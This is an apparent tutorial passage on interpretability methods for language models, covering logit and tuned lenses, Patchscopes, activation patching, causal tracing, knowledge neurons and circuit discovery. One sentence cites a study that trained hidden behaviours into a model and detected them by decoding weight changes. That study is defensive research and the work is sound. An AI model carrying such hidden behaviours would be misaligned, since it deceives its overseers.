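$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h^l + b_l)$$

The matrix $A_l$ can undo a change of axes, and the vector $b_l$ can add a missing constant. In the toy model, $A_l$ can swap the two entries of (1, 7), or $b_l$ can add (6, −6). Either change gives (7, 1), which decodes to "Seattle".

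Belrose and colleagues trained these corrections to make the decoded distribution match the model's final output. They kept the model fixed and trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. For GPT-2 XL, $A_l$ has 2.6 million entries, compared with about 80 million for a new unembedding at each layer. The trained lens had much lower bias than the logit lens and better predictions at every depth. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, so users may not need a new lens for every fine-tuned version.

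A drawback of training a lens to predict the final answer is that it can use any cue that correlates with that answer. For example, if a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the tuned lens might show "four" at a layer where the model is still working with "heart". According to Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, this tendency to skip ahead was one reason for developing the Jacobian lens.

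In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) derive their correction from the model's computation. They calculate how a small change in $h^l$ would shift the final residual vectors at the same position and all later ones, then average over a thousand prompts. This gives one matrix $J_l$ per layer, and the reading is $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h^l))$. The top tokens are words that the vector tends to make the model output at some point, not necessarily next, so "heart" is more likely to appear.

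For each prompt, fitting the lens takes one backward pass per entry of the residual vector, or 1,600 passes for GPT-2 XL. Neuronpedia hosts ready-made lenses for some open models. *Silent Dissent* (2026) used these for Qwen and Llama but refitted the one for Gemma, because the hosted lens came from the base model and the study used the instruction-tuned one. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. The basic version of the method covers only single-token concepts, so it would struggle with a date that the model splits into two tokens.

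### Decoding a single neuron

The same projection works on an MLP neuron's value vector $v_i$. The product $W_U v_i$ gives every token a score, and the highest-scoring tokens suggest what the neuron promotes. This requires no prompt, because $v_i$ is fixed and the prompt only determines $m_i$, the activation that scales it. In models with gated MLPs, such as Llama, $m_i$ can be strongly negative, and the neuron then suppresses its highest-scoring tokens.

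Value vectors in early and middle layers have the same problem as residual vectors, because later layers may transform them before they reach the unembedding. Some evidence comes from Petrowitsch and colleagues, who trained hidden behaviours into Qwen3.5-4B and decoded the main directions in which the weights had changed. In all 12 settings, a refined Jacobian lens ranked a word naming the behaviour higher than the plain unembedding did. They tested weight differences, not neurons, but the plain unembedding probably understates what many neurons encode too.

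LM-Debugger provides an interface for this projection. The user types a prompt, and the trace view shows each layer's top tokens before and after the MLP update, along with the ten most active value vectors. Each vector has an identifier, such as L17D4005 for layer 17, neuron 4005, and clicking it shows the tokens the vector promotes. The tool doesn't show attention updates, but users can infer their effect by comparing the top tokens after one layer's MLP with those before the next layer's MLP.

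Geva and colleagues traced "This book is for" through a 24-layer GPT-2. At layer 10 the top tokens were "the", "sale", "example" and "a", which mostly concern the book's purpose. At layer 15 the list also included "anyone", and by layer 20 it began with "beginners", "anyone" and "adults". The tokens for the value vectors changed similarly, from "instance" in layer 2 to "people" in layer 20.

The ten vectors shown are only a small part of a layer's output, which usually combines hundreds of neurons. According to Benz and colleagues, who kept this view in KnowledgeDebugger, the tool ranks the vectors by activation alone. A neuron with a moderate activation and a long value vector can contribute more than one near the top of the list.

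LM-Debugger also stores the top tokens of every value vector in a search index, so a user can start from a concept instead of a prompt. Geva and colleagues searched for "software", "developer" and "engineer" and found two suitable vectors. The model had originally completed "My wife is working as a" with "nurse", "teacher" or "waitress". When they switched on those two vectors, out of roughly 98,000 in the model, the top predictions became "software", "programmer", "consultant" and "developer".

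Switching a vector on sets its activation to the highest value in its layer, and switching it off sets the activation to zero. The software experiment shows that the vectors can make the model more likely to produce certain words, which is good evidence that the decoded labels are right. It doesn't show that the model uses those vectors for this prompt, which one could test by switching off a vector that is already active and checking whether the answer changes.

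Geva and colleagues also steered restaurant reviews by switching on five or six vectors for each sentiment. They call the effect clear across all the examples but print only four, and one of the continuations meant to be negative, "too far for us to get lost", is not clearly negative.

### Patchscopes: having the model describe a vector

All these lenses return lists of tokens. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the model to turn a vector into text. It runs a source prompt and saves the vector at one position and layer. It then runs a second prompt containing a placeholder, replaces the placeholder's vector with the saved one, and lets the model continue writing.

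The second prompt determines what the researcher learns. If it gives a few descriptions of other people and things, followed by "x", the model describes whatever the vector represents. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the vector at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales" in Vicuna 13B. From layers 1 and 2, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, and from layer 4, a title held by female sovereigns and queens consort. From layer 6, it described Diana herself, with her dates. The last token is "Wales", so the early layers seem to represent the country and the later ones seem to combine it with the words before it. A logit lens would have trouble showing this because it decodes early layers poorly and no single token means "Diana, Princess of Wales".

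One method predicts the model's next token using a prompt that repeats arbitrary tokens, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; x →". From layer 10 upwards, it matched the final prediction more often than the logit lens or a tuned lens in all four models tested. Every method did badly in the first ten layers.

They also compared Patchscopes with probes at extracting facts from GPT-J. For example, to get the largest city from a vector for "United States", they put the vector in place of "x" in the prompt "The largest city in x". Patchscopes did significantly better on six of 12 tasks and significantly worse on one. It identified a company's chief executive with 47.8% accuracy, against 5.0% for the probe. However, half the tasks had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe. The scoring also favoured Patchscopes, because its answer counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in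 20 generated tokens for at least one target layer, whereas the probe had a single guess.

A more basic problem is that the second run can supply the answer. Suppose the saved vector identifies the Space Needle but contains nothing about its location. A researcher puts it in place of x in "x is located in the city of", and the model writes "Seattle". The layers after the patch may have looked up the city during the second run, just as they would if the prompt named the tower. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that later computation can add information. Their method does guarantee that nothing else from the source prompt enters the second run.

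The Diana example is less vulnerable, because the question is which entity the vector identifies, and the model can't answer that without the vector. For questions about attributes, putting the vector into a late layer of the second run helps, because it leaves less computation for looking anything up. Running the second prompt with the placeholder untouched also shows what the model would answer without the vector. The risk is greater when the second run uses a larger model. Ghandeharioun and colleagues got better descriptions by moving vectors from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B, but some of the extra detail may come from knowledge stored only in the larger model.

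### Two logit-lens toolkits from 2025

*LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) extends the logit lens to Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. It records four vectors in each layer: the attention output, the residual vector after attention, the MLP output and the residual vector after the whole layer. A user can see whether a predicted word such as "Seattle" first appears after attention or after the MLP. The toolkit also draws heatmaps and processes prompts in batches. Wang reports no measurements of accuracy or speed, and the paper's only example uses the older Llama 2 7B. General libraries such as NNsight now also load Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, so the toolkit's main benefit is convenience.

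LLM-Microscope combines the logit lens with measurements that don't depend on the vocabulary. One measures how far each token departs from the best linear map between consecutive layers. Another estimates how much of the preceding text a token's activations retain. Razzhigaev and colleagues train a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from a single token's vectors and use the reconstruction error as the score. The toolkit also plots the error in predicting the true next token at each layer. Anyone can try the toolkit in a browser.

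Reconstruction worked best from punctuation and words like "the", and worst from nouns. When Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted common function words from MMLU questions, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 43.0% to 36.5%. They take this as evidence that models store context in such tokens, but the deletion also makes the questions ungrammatical, which could itself lower accuracy. Still, decoding only the tokens of a subject's name may miss information that the model stores at a nearby comma.

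### The early "Seattle"

A correct reading can mislead. For example, "Seattle" appeared in KnowledgeDebugger's top-ten lists at layers 2 and 3 of GPT-2 XL when the prompt ended in "downtown", but not when Benz and colleagues moved that word earlier in the prompt ("In the downtown district you will spot the iconic Space Needle of").

Their suspicion of a simple word association fits how the lens works. When "downtown" comes last, the lens decodes the vector at that word, which after two or three layers probably still reflects mainly the word itself. In the rephrasing, the lens decodes the vector at "of".

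The rephrasing changes both the last word and the sentence structure, so it can't separate their effects. A cleaner test would keep "downtown" at the end and replace the Space Needle with a landmark in Chicago. If "Seattle" still appeared at layer 3, the Space Needle would not be the cause. *Silent Dissent* uses this kind of control throughout, counting how often the expected name reaches the top 100 tokens and subtracting the rate for an unrelated name. A tuned lens would also need a control, because its training favours associations that help predict the answer.

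Even a reading that passes this test shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues found that directions important to the tuned lens tend to influence the model's output disproportionately, but a tendency across many directions can't show whether GPT-2 XL uses the "Seattle" at layer 3.

One could test this by removing the "Seattle" direction from the vector at layer 3 and letting the model finish. If the probability of "Seattle" falls, the early association contributes to the answer, even if it has nothing to do with the Space Needle. If the probability stays the same, the model either did not use the early "Seattle" or made up for its loss in later layers.

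## Finding where a fact is stored

Removing the "Seattle" direction at layer 3 would test only one place in the model. To locate a fact, researchers run such tests at many layers and token positions and compare the effects. They can intervene on whole vectors, which shows the effect at each layer and position, or score individual neurons.

### Activation patching

Activation patching starts from two prompts that have the same form but different answers. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The method takes three runs:

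1. In the clean run, the model reads the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the software saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt and should predict "Rome".
3. In the patched run, the model reads the Colosseum prompt again, but the software replaces one activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the model now answers "Paris", the patched activation was enough to carry the difference between the two landmarks. In NNsight, with GPT-2 XL loaded as before, the clean and patched runs look like this:

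```python
with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in"):
    clean = model.transformer.h[15].output[0, -3].save()

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in"):
    model.transformer.h[15].output[0, -3] = clean
    patched = model.lm_head.output[0, -1].save()
```

Both prompts end in "is in", so index −3 is the last token of the subject in each, however many tokens come before it.

Most patches change the answer only partly, so researchers need a measure. A common one is the logit difference, $\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Paris}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{Rome})$. The recovered fraction compares its value in the three runs:

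$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\mathrm{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 in the clean run, 0.0 in the corrupted run and 3.0 in the patched run. The patch has recovered 3.0 of a possible 4.0, or 75%. A corrupted value of 0.0 means that the model assigns both cities the same probability. If the corrupted prompt were about the Colosseum, the model would normally favour Rome. With a corrupted value of −4.0, the same patched value would mean a recovery of 7.0 out of 8.0, or 87.5%. A negative fraction means that the patch pushed the model further away from "Paris".

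Recovered fractions for different components don't have to add up to 100%. Patching either of two components alone recovers 100% if each can supply the answer by itself, but nothing if the model needs both. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard patching effect mixes a component's own contribution with its interactions with other components. In a well-studied group of GPT-2 attention heads, patching overstated the importance of some components and missed others entirely. Even if patching a component leaves the answer unchanged, that component may hold half of what the model needs. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these techniques for non-experts, therefore goes too far in treating an unchanged answer as a sign that the information lies elsewhere.

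### Causal tracing

Causal tracing, the version that Meng and colleagues developed for facts, needs only one prompt, because it damages the subject with random noise instead of swapping it. For "The Space Needle is in downtown", the algorithm is:

1. Run the prompt and save the residual vector $h_i^l$ for every token $i$ and layer $l$. Record $P[o]$, the probability of the correct answer $o$ ("Seattle").
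2. Run the prompt again with noise added to the embeddings of the subject tokens. Record the lower probability $P_*[o]$.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved vector at one token and one layer, and let the model compute everything after it as usual. Record $P_{*,\,h_i^l}[o]$.
4. Repeat step 3 for every token and layer.

The total effect is the damage that the noise does, and the indirect effect is how much of it one restored vector undoes:

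$$\mathrm{TE} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \mathrm{IE}(h_i^l) = P_{*,\,h_i^l}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Meng and colleagues used ten noise samples for each prompt. A ten-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, therefore requires 4,800 restored runs, although software can process many of them in one batch.

They applied this to 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. The noise reduced the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points before rounding. The most effective vectors were in two places. One was at the end of the prompt in the last layers, as one would expect. The other was at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. Restoring a single vector there, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half the total effect. (An appendix to the same paper says that this restoration raised the probability to 15.0%, which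 would be a gain of only 6.5 points.)

A residual vector contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this result doesn't show that layer 15 retrieved the answer. To find out what did, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention separately. They restored ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single MLP or attention module generally had a negligible effect. At the last subject token, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention 1.6. The evidence therefore points to a stretch of about ten layers around layer 17, in which no single layer accounts for most of the effect.

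In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the subject but held the later MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. Vectors from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those from higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs to their noisy values instead showed no such pattern. It seems that an early vector can identify the Space Needle, but the middle MLPs have to process it before it helps the model answer "Seattle". They propose that these MLPs add the subject's properties to the residual stream and that attention later copies them to the end of the prompt.

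Meng and colleagues also found the two sites in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which studies models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, reports both sites in all four models it traced. Fine-tuning may not move the sites much. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) patched activations between true and false statements, such as statements about which country a city is in, and found almost the same important locations in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B.

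Individual facts can differ from the average. The decisive token was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric". For a prompt about where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame". The model may have predicted a French city from the title alone, and causal tracing can't distinguish such a guess from a recalled fact.

### Choices that change the result

Zhang and Nanda tested how much the map depends on the experimenter's choices. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the MLPs of GPT-2 XL at the last subject token, usually five layers at a time. When they corrupted the subject with noise, they found a clear peak around layer 16, much as Meng and colleagues had. When they swapped the subject for a similar one instead, the peak was hardly visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

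Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training, and so disrupts its machinery as well as removing information. Their evidence comes from a different task, completing "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". In GPT-2 small, certain attention heads copy the name they attend to, and they normally give 58% of their attention to "Mary". When noise is added to the second "John", they split their attention between the names, 26% to 21%. Restoring a group of earlier heads that guide them recovered the whole logit difference when names had been swapped, but only about half of it when noise had been added. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results based on noise are wrong.

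The two kinds of corruption also measure different things. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both European landmarks, so swapping them reveals only the activations that distinguish them. Noise can also destroy the information that the subject is a landmark, and the measured effect of restoring a vector then includes recovering that information. This could account for part of the difference in height.

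The choice of metric affects which tokens look important. Zhang and Nanda divided the effect at the last subject token, summed over layers, by the effect at the middle tokens of the subject:

| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last subject token has by far the largest effect when the effect is measured by probability. When it is measured by logit difference, that token's lead over the others is small, and it disappears when noise is added. Meng and colleagues measured only probability, so these results weaken the claim that the model retrieves facts specifically at the last subject token.

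The metrics disagree because softmax isn't linear. If "Paris" and "Rome" were the only possible answers, raising the logit difference from −4 to −2 would increase the probability of "Paris" from 2% to 12%, while the same increase from −1 to 1 would raise it from 27% to 73%. Probability therefore exaggerates the effect of patches that bring the model close to switching answers. It can also hide components that work against the correct answer, because if corruption has already reduced the probability to 3%, no patch can lower it by more than three percentage points.

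A weakness of the logit difference is that it depends on which wrong answer the researcher chooses. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) gives the example "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", with "Virginia" as the right answer and "Milan" as the wrong one. A component that merely favours American places would increase this difference, so it could be mistaken for one that stores the road's location. Using "Maryland" as the wrong answer would be a harder test. The subject also contains the answer, so a trace may detect the model copying a word rather than recalling a fact.

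Patching several layers together can exaggerate a peak too. Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of patching layers jointly with the sum of the effects of patching them one by one. With noise as the corruption method and probability as the metric, as in Meng and colleagues' work, the joint peak was 1.40 times as high as the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. One possible reason is that a joint patch stops corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers. Another is that the layers produce the answer together, in which case the joint effect is real but comes from the whole group.

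Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping the subject, measuring the logit difference and patching single layers first. A swap requires a similar subject with the same number of tokens, and they accept noise when there isn't one.

### Scoring individual neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for facts in single MLP neurons. They used BERT, a model that fills in blanks, with prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". Their score for neuron $i$ in layer $l$ is an integrated gradient:

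$$\mathrm{Attr}(w_i^{(l)}) = \bar{w}_i^{(l)} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P_x(\alpha\, \bar{w}_i^{(l)})}{\partial w_i^{(l)}}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $w_i^{(l)}$ is the neuron's activation and $\bar{w}_i^{(l)}$ is its normal value on that prompt. $P_x(\cdot)$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is set to the value in brackets. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its normal value, and the integral adds up how strongly the probability responds along the way. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum over 20 steps.

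If only this neuron changes, the formula reduces to $P_x(\bar{w}_i^{(l)}) - P_x(0)$. For example, if the probability of "Dublin" is 40% normally and 30% with the neuron set to zero, the score is 0.10. But BERT-base has 36,864 such neurons, so scaling each one separately would take over 700,000 gradient calculations per prompt. Dai and colleagues report 13.3 seconds per fact with nine prompts, which suggests that their code scales many neurons together. In that case, each score is one neuron's share of a joint effect, which may differ from the effect of switching off that neuron alone.

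For each prompt, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" keeps neurons that score above 20% of the highest score. To remove neurons that respond to wording or grammar, it then keeps only those that most prompts for the same fact have in common. The paper reports an average of 4.13 knowledge neurons per fact, but this is little evidence of how BERT stores facts, because the required overlap between prompts was adjusted until the average fell between two and five.

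Experiments that changed these neurons give better evidence. Setting them to zero reduced the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations increased it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen for their high activation changed the probability by less than 2%. Pairs of facts with different relations shared only 0.09 knowledge neurons on average. Still, a 29% reduction would only lower a probability of 40% to about 28%, so the model keeps most of its ability to produce the answer without these neurons.

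Dai and colleagues found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, whereas Meng and colleagues' causal traces point to middle layers. The two methods looked at different positions in the text. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, where the model predicts the answer, so they could not have found a neuron that acts at the subject.

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, use a simpler score in their editing method, FiNE. For neuron $i$ in layer $l$ and answer token $t$, it is

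$$c_{(i,l,t)} = q_{i,-1}^{l}\,\big(W_u W_{\text{out}}^{l}\big)_{t,i}$$

where $q_{i,-1}^{l}$ is the neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt, $W_u$ is the unembedding matrix and $W_{\text{out}}^{l}$ is the MLP's second matrix. The bracket is the score that LM-Debugger uses to label a neuron. If a neuron has an activation of 2.0 and adds 1.5 to the "Seattle" logit for each unit of activation, its score is 3.0. FiNE takes the highest-scoring neurons for each token of the answer and combines the lists, so it can handle answers of several tokens.

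FiNE needs no gradients and gets all the activations from one run of the model. However, it counts only what a neuron adds directly to the answer's logit, so it misses neurons that act through later layers or at an earlier token such as "Needle". A neuron that promotes every city equally would also get a high score for "Seattle". Pan and colleagues exclude the last few layers from the search because changing them can damage the model's fluency. That makes sense for editing, but FiNE's results therefore can't show whether those layers contribute to a fact.

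### Different phrasings, different locations

If a fact has a fixed location, a method should find it however the prompt is worded. Benz and colleagues checked this for causal tracing by running KnowledgeDebugger on GPT-2 XL, using only prompts that the model completed correctly. The Eiffel Tower fact traced to three different layers:

| Prompt | Layer |
|---|---|
| "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" | 16 |
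| "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" | 12 |
| "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in" | 20 |

The Space Needle traces described earlier (layers 18 and 14) were closer together. These are a few hand-picked prompts, and the paper gives one layer for each, without the effects at neighbouring layers. If a peak is broad, a small change in wording could easily move its highest point. Layers 12 to 20 also fit inside the ten-layer window that Meng and colleagues used for MLPs. The results are compatible with a stable region in the middle of the model, as Benz and colleagues say, but they undermine the practice of taking one layer from one trace as the place where a fact is stored. This matters because some editing methods choose a layer this way.

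A much larger test covers knowledge neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, gave GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and LLaMA3 8B several phrasings of each fact and found the neurons for each phrasing with three attribution methods, including Dai and colleagues'. If $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of neurons for phrasing $i$, their consistency score is

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{\text{number of neurons in more than one } \mathcal{N}_i}{\text{number of neurons in any } \mathcal{N}_i}$$

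Suppose three phrasings give the neuron sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {A, B, F}. Two of the six neurons, A and B, appear in more than one set, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. This is generous, since B counts even though one phrasing lacks it.

With a fixed cut-off, all three methods classed 42% of facts in GPT-2 as inconsistent, 55% in LLaMA2 7B and 77% in LLaMA3 8B. These percentages depend on the cut-off, but the raw scores are low both above and below it. Even the facts classed as consistent in LLaMA3 8B scored only 0.16 to 0.19 on average, depending on the method.

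Chen and colleagues also tried to erase facts by setting the weights of the neurons for one phrasing to zero. For inconsistent facts in LLaMA3 8B, the erasure carried over to other phrasings with a score of only 0.04, against 0.30 for consistent ones. Erasing the neurons for every phrasing raised the score to 0.40 but doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Even on the original wording, however, the success score was only about 0.3 for both kinds of fact, which suggests that the attribution methods miss much of what produces the answer.

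From these results, Chen and colleagues conclude that for many facts, the neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, which they call query localization. They propose that attention selects which neurons to use for a given wording. In support, they show that suppressing strong attention scores lowers the activation of the query's knowledge neurons but hardly affects other neurons.

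Their improved method supports a milder conclusion. It scores each neuron by its average across phrasings, minus a penalty for variation. In LLaMA3 8B, the effect of erasing the neurons it selected for inconsistent facts carried over to other phrasings with a score of 0.30, and perplexity rose by only 9%. So some neurons do seem to matter across wordings, even if they are not the top-scoring ones for any single prompt. Anyone using a neuron-scoring tool would do well to average over several phrasings before picking neurons.

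Some of the variation may come from the model rather than the methods. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions and found that many answers switched between right and wrong, with mismatch rates above 23% in some cases. If rewording a question changes the answer, it must also change the computation, so a good method should detect a difference. Changed answers can't explain Benz and colleagues' results, because they kept only prompts that the model answered correctly.

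Studies from 2026 suggest that whether a fact can be located also depends on the kind of knowledge. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used causal tracing on prompts that ask for the date and found no layer or token position that mattered across prompt types. By contrast, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) looked for neurons that respond to each of 200 well-known entities, and found them in the early layers of Qwen2.5 7B for a substantial share of the entities. Suppressing these neurons made the model fail to recall facts about the entity, and activating just one was often enough to steer the model towards those facts. The evidence was weaker in the other models tested.

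These entity neurons don't necessarily contradict query localization. A model could recognise the Space Needle with the same few neurons every time, then retrieve its city through different neurons depending on how the question is worded. A test could look for both kinds of neuron using the same entities and phrasings.

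## Tracing the components that retrieve a fact

If one group of neurons detects mentions of the Space Needle and another produces "Seattle", the first group's output must somehow reach the second. Circuit-finding tools search for the connected set of components that produces an answer.

### The model as a graph

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the input to any component is the sum of the outputs of all the components before it. One can therefore draw the model as a graph. The nodes are the token embeddings, attention heads, MLPs and final output, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that reads its output. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) count 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, treating each head's query, key and value inputs as separate destinations.

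Patching a node changes what every later component reads from it, while patching an edge changes the input of only one reader. A circuit is a subgraph that supposedly does the work for a given task. To test one, Hanna and colleagues run the model on a clean prompt but supply corrupted values along every edge outside the circuit $C$:

$$x_v = \sum_{u \to v\, \in\, C} z_u \;+ \sum_{u \to v\, \notin\, C} z'_u$$

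Here $x_v$ is the input to component $v$, $z_u$ is the output of component $u$ in this run, and $z'_u$ is its output on the corrupted prompt. The circuit is faithful if the model still behaves as it does when intact. The usual faithfulness score has the same form as the recovered fraction in activation patching, with 0 for the corrupted prompt and 1 for the full model.

Researchers test most of these tools on indirect object identification (IOI), in which a prompt names two people and then repeats one of them, as in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model should complete the sentence with the other name, "Mary".

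GPT-2 small gets about 80% of indirect object identification (IOI) prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026). In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues explained how it does this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. These include name-mover heads, which copy the answer to the end of the prompt, and S-inhibition heads, which suppress the repeated name. IOI requires no stored fact because the answer is in the prompt, so a tool that recovers the IOI circuit may still do badly at tracing how a model recalls a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle.

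### Following one prediction back through the model

The *LM Transparency Tool*, which Meta released in 2024, draws a graph for a single prediction. It uses the information flow routes method, which needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt. The method starts from the final residual vector at the chosen position and splits it into the terms that add up to it, such as the MLP's output and what attention brought from each earlier token. It estimates how much each term contributes, keeps the terms above a threshold, and moves back to the vectors they came from. It repeats this process until it reaches the prompt.

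The tool displays the surviving connections in a browser. Clicking an attention connection shows its individual heads, with a map of where each head attends and another of how much each attended token contributes. Clicking an MLP shows the neurons that contributed most. This ranking avoids a weakness of LM-Debugger, which ranks neurons by activation alone. The tool also applies the logit lens to any residual vector, head or neuron. In one example, OPT-125m must complete the end year of a war that began in 1732, and the display shows the MLP at layer 10 promoting numbers above 32.

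If Meng and colleagues' account of factual recall is right, the graph for the Space Needle prompt should contain MLPs at "Needle" and an attention connection from there to the final "of". A user could check this in a few minutes on GPT-2, OPT or Llama 2, the three model families the tool supports on installation. Its developers tested it on models of up to 30 billion parameters and say it is 100 times faster than typical patching methods.

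A component can contribute a lot to a vector but have little effect on the answer, because its contribution may matter only for grammar or may be cancelled by later layers. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used information flow routes alongside patching to compare languages, notes that the method tends to find larger circuits and more generic components. The tool is therefore better suited to suggesting components to test than to showing which ones retrieve a fact.

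### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Automatic Circuit DisCovery, or ACDC, tests edges by intervention. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe this procedure:

1. Run the model on the corrupted prompts, save the activations, and start with the full graph.
2. Go through the nodes in reverse order, beginning with the output.
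3. For each edge into the current node, replace the clean value with the corrupted one. Measure how far the output probabilities now are from the full model's, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
4. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

The remaining edges are the circuit. In one test, GPT-2 small had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

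The procedure is greedy, so early decisions affect later ones. If two heads can each supply "Seattle" alone, ACDC may remove the first one it tests and keep the second, and the redundancy will not appear in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one case in which the order of testing changed the result. The threshold also applies to each removal separately, so thousands of small losses can add up. Conmy and colleagues also report that ACDC is very sensitive to the choice of corrupted prompts and fails in some settings.

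### Edge attribution patching

ACDC needs a run of the model for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) present in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates the effects of all the edges together. Corrupting the edge from $u$ to $v$ changes the input of $v$ by $z'_u - z_u$. If the metric $M$, such as a logit difference, responded to this change in a straight line, the effect would be

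$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}$$

with the gradient taken from the clean run. This is corrupted minus clean, multiplied by the gradient of the metric. A negative score means that corrupting the edge should lower the metric, so the edge supports the correct answer.

Suppose an attention head outputs (2, 1) on the Space Needle prompt and (0, 2) on a prompt about another landmark, a difference of (−2, 1). If the gradient at the receiving component is (0.6, 0.2), edge attribution patching (EAP) gives the edge from the head to that component a score of −2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.2 = −1.0. EAP therefore predicts that corrupting this edge would reduce a logit difference of 4.0 to 3.0. Actually patching the edge might reduce it to 2.5, a true effect of −1.5.

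The sign of an edge's score depends on the tool's convention. CircuitKIT, a toolkit from 2026, subtracts the corrupted activation from the clean one, so an edge that supports the answer gets a positive score. The convention doesn't affect a ranking by absolute value, but anyone who keeps only positive scores should check it first.

EAP's estimates can be poor. On a task in which a small model completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the results of real patching ($R^2 = 0.27$) and overstated the effects roughly twofold. Rough estimates can still separate important edges from the thousands that do almost nothing, and EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks.

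### EAP-IG and flat gradients

The straight-line estimate in edge attribution patching (EAP) fails badly when the metric is flat at the clean prompt. For example, a head might output a single number $x$, with a logit difference that equals $4x$ until $x$ reaches 1 and then stays at 4. If $x$ is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the head lowers the logit difference from 4 to 0. But the gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, so EAP gives the head a score of zero.

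Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG, borrows the idea of integrated gradients and averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts:

$$s(u \to v) = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \,\frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_v}\right|_{e' + \frac{k}{m}(e - e')}$$

where $e$ and $e'$ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. With $m = 5$, and assuming that the head's output changes in proportion to the blend, $x$ takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The gradients are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0, which average 1.6. The score is −2 × 1.6 = −3.2, much closer to the true effect of −4.

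These are approximate costs for one pair of prompts on GPT-2 small:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Information flow routes | 1 | 0 |
| Patching every edge | 32,500 | 0 |
| ACDC | up to 32,500 | 0 |
| EAP | 2 | 1 |
| EAP-IG, five steps | 6 | 5 |

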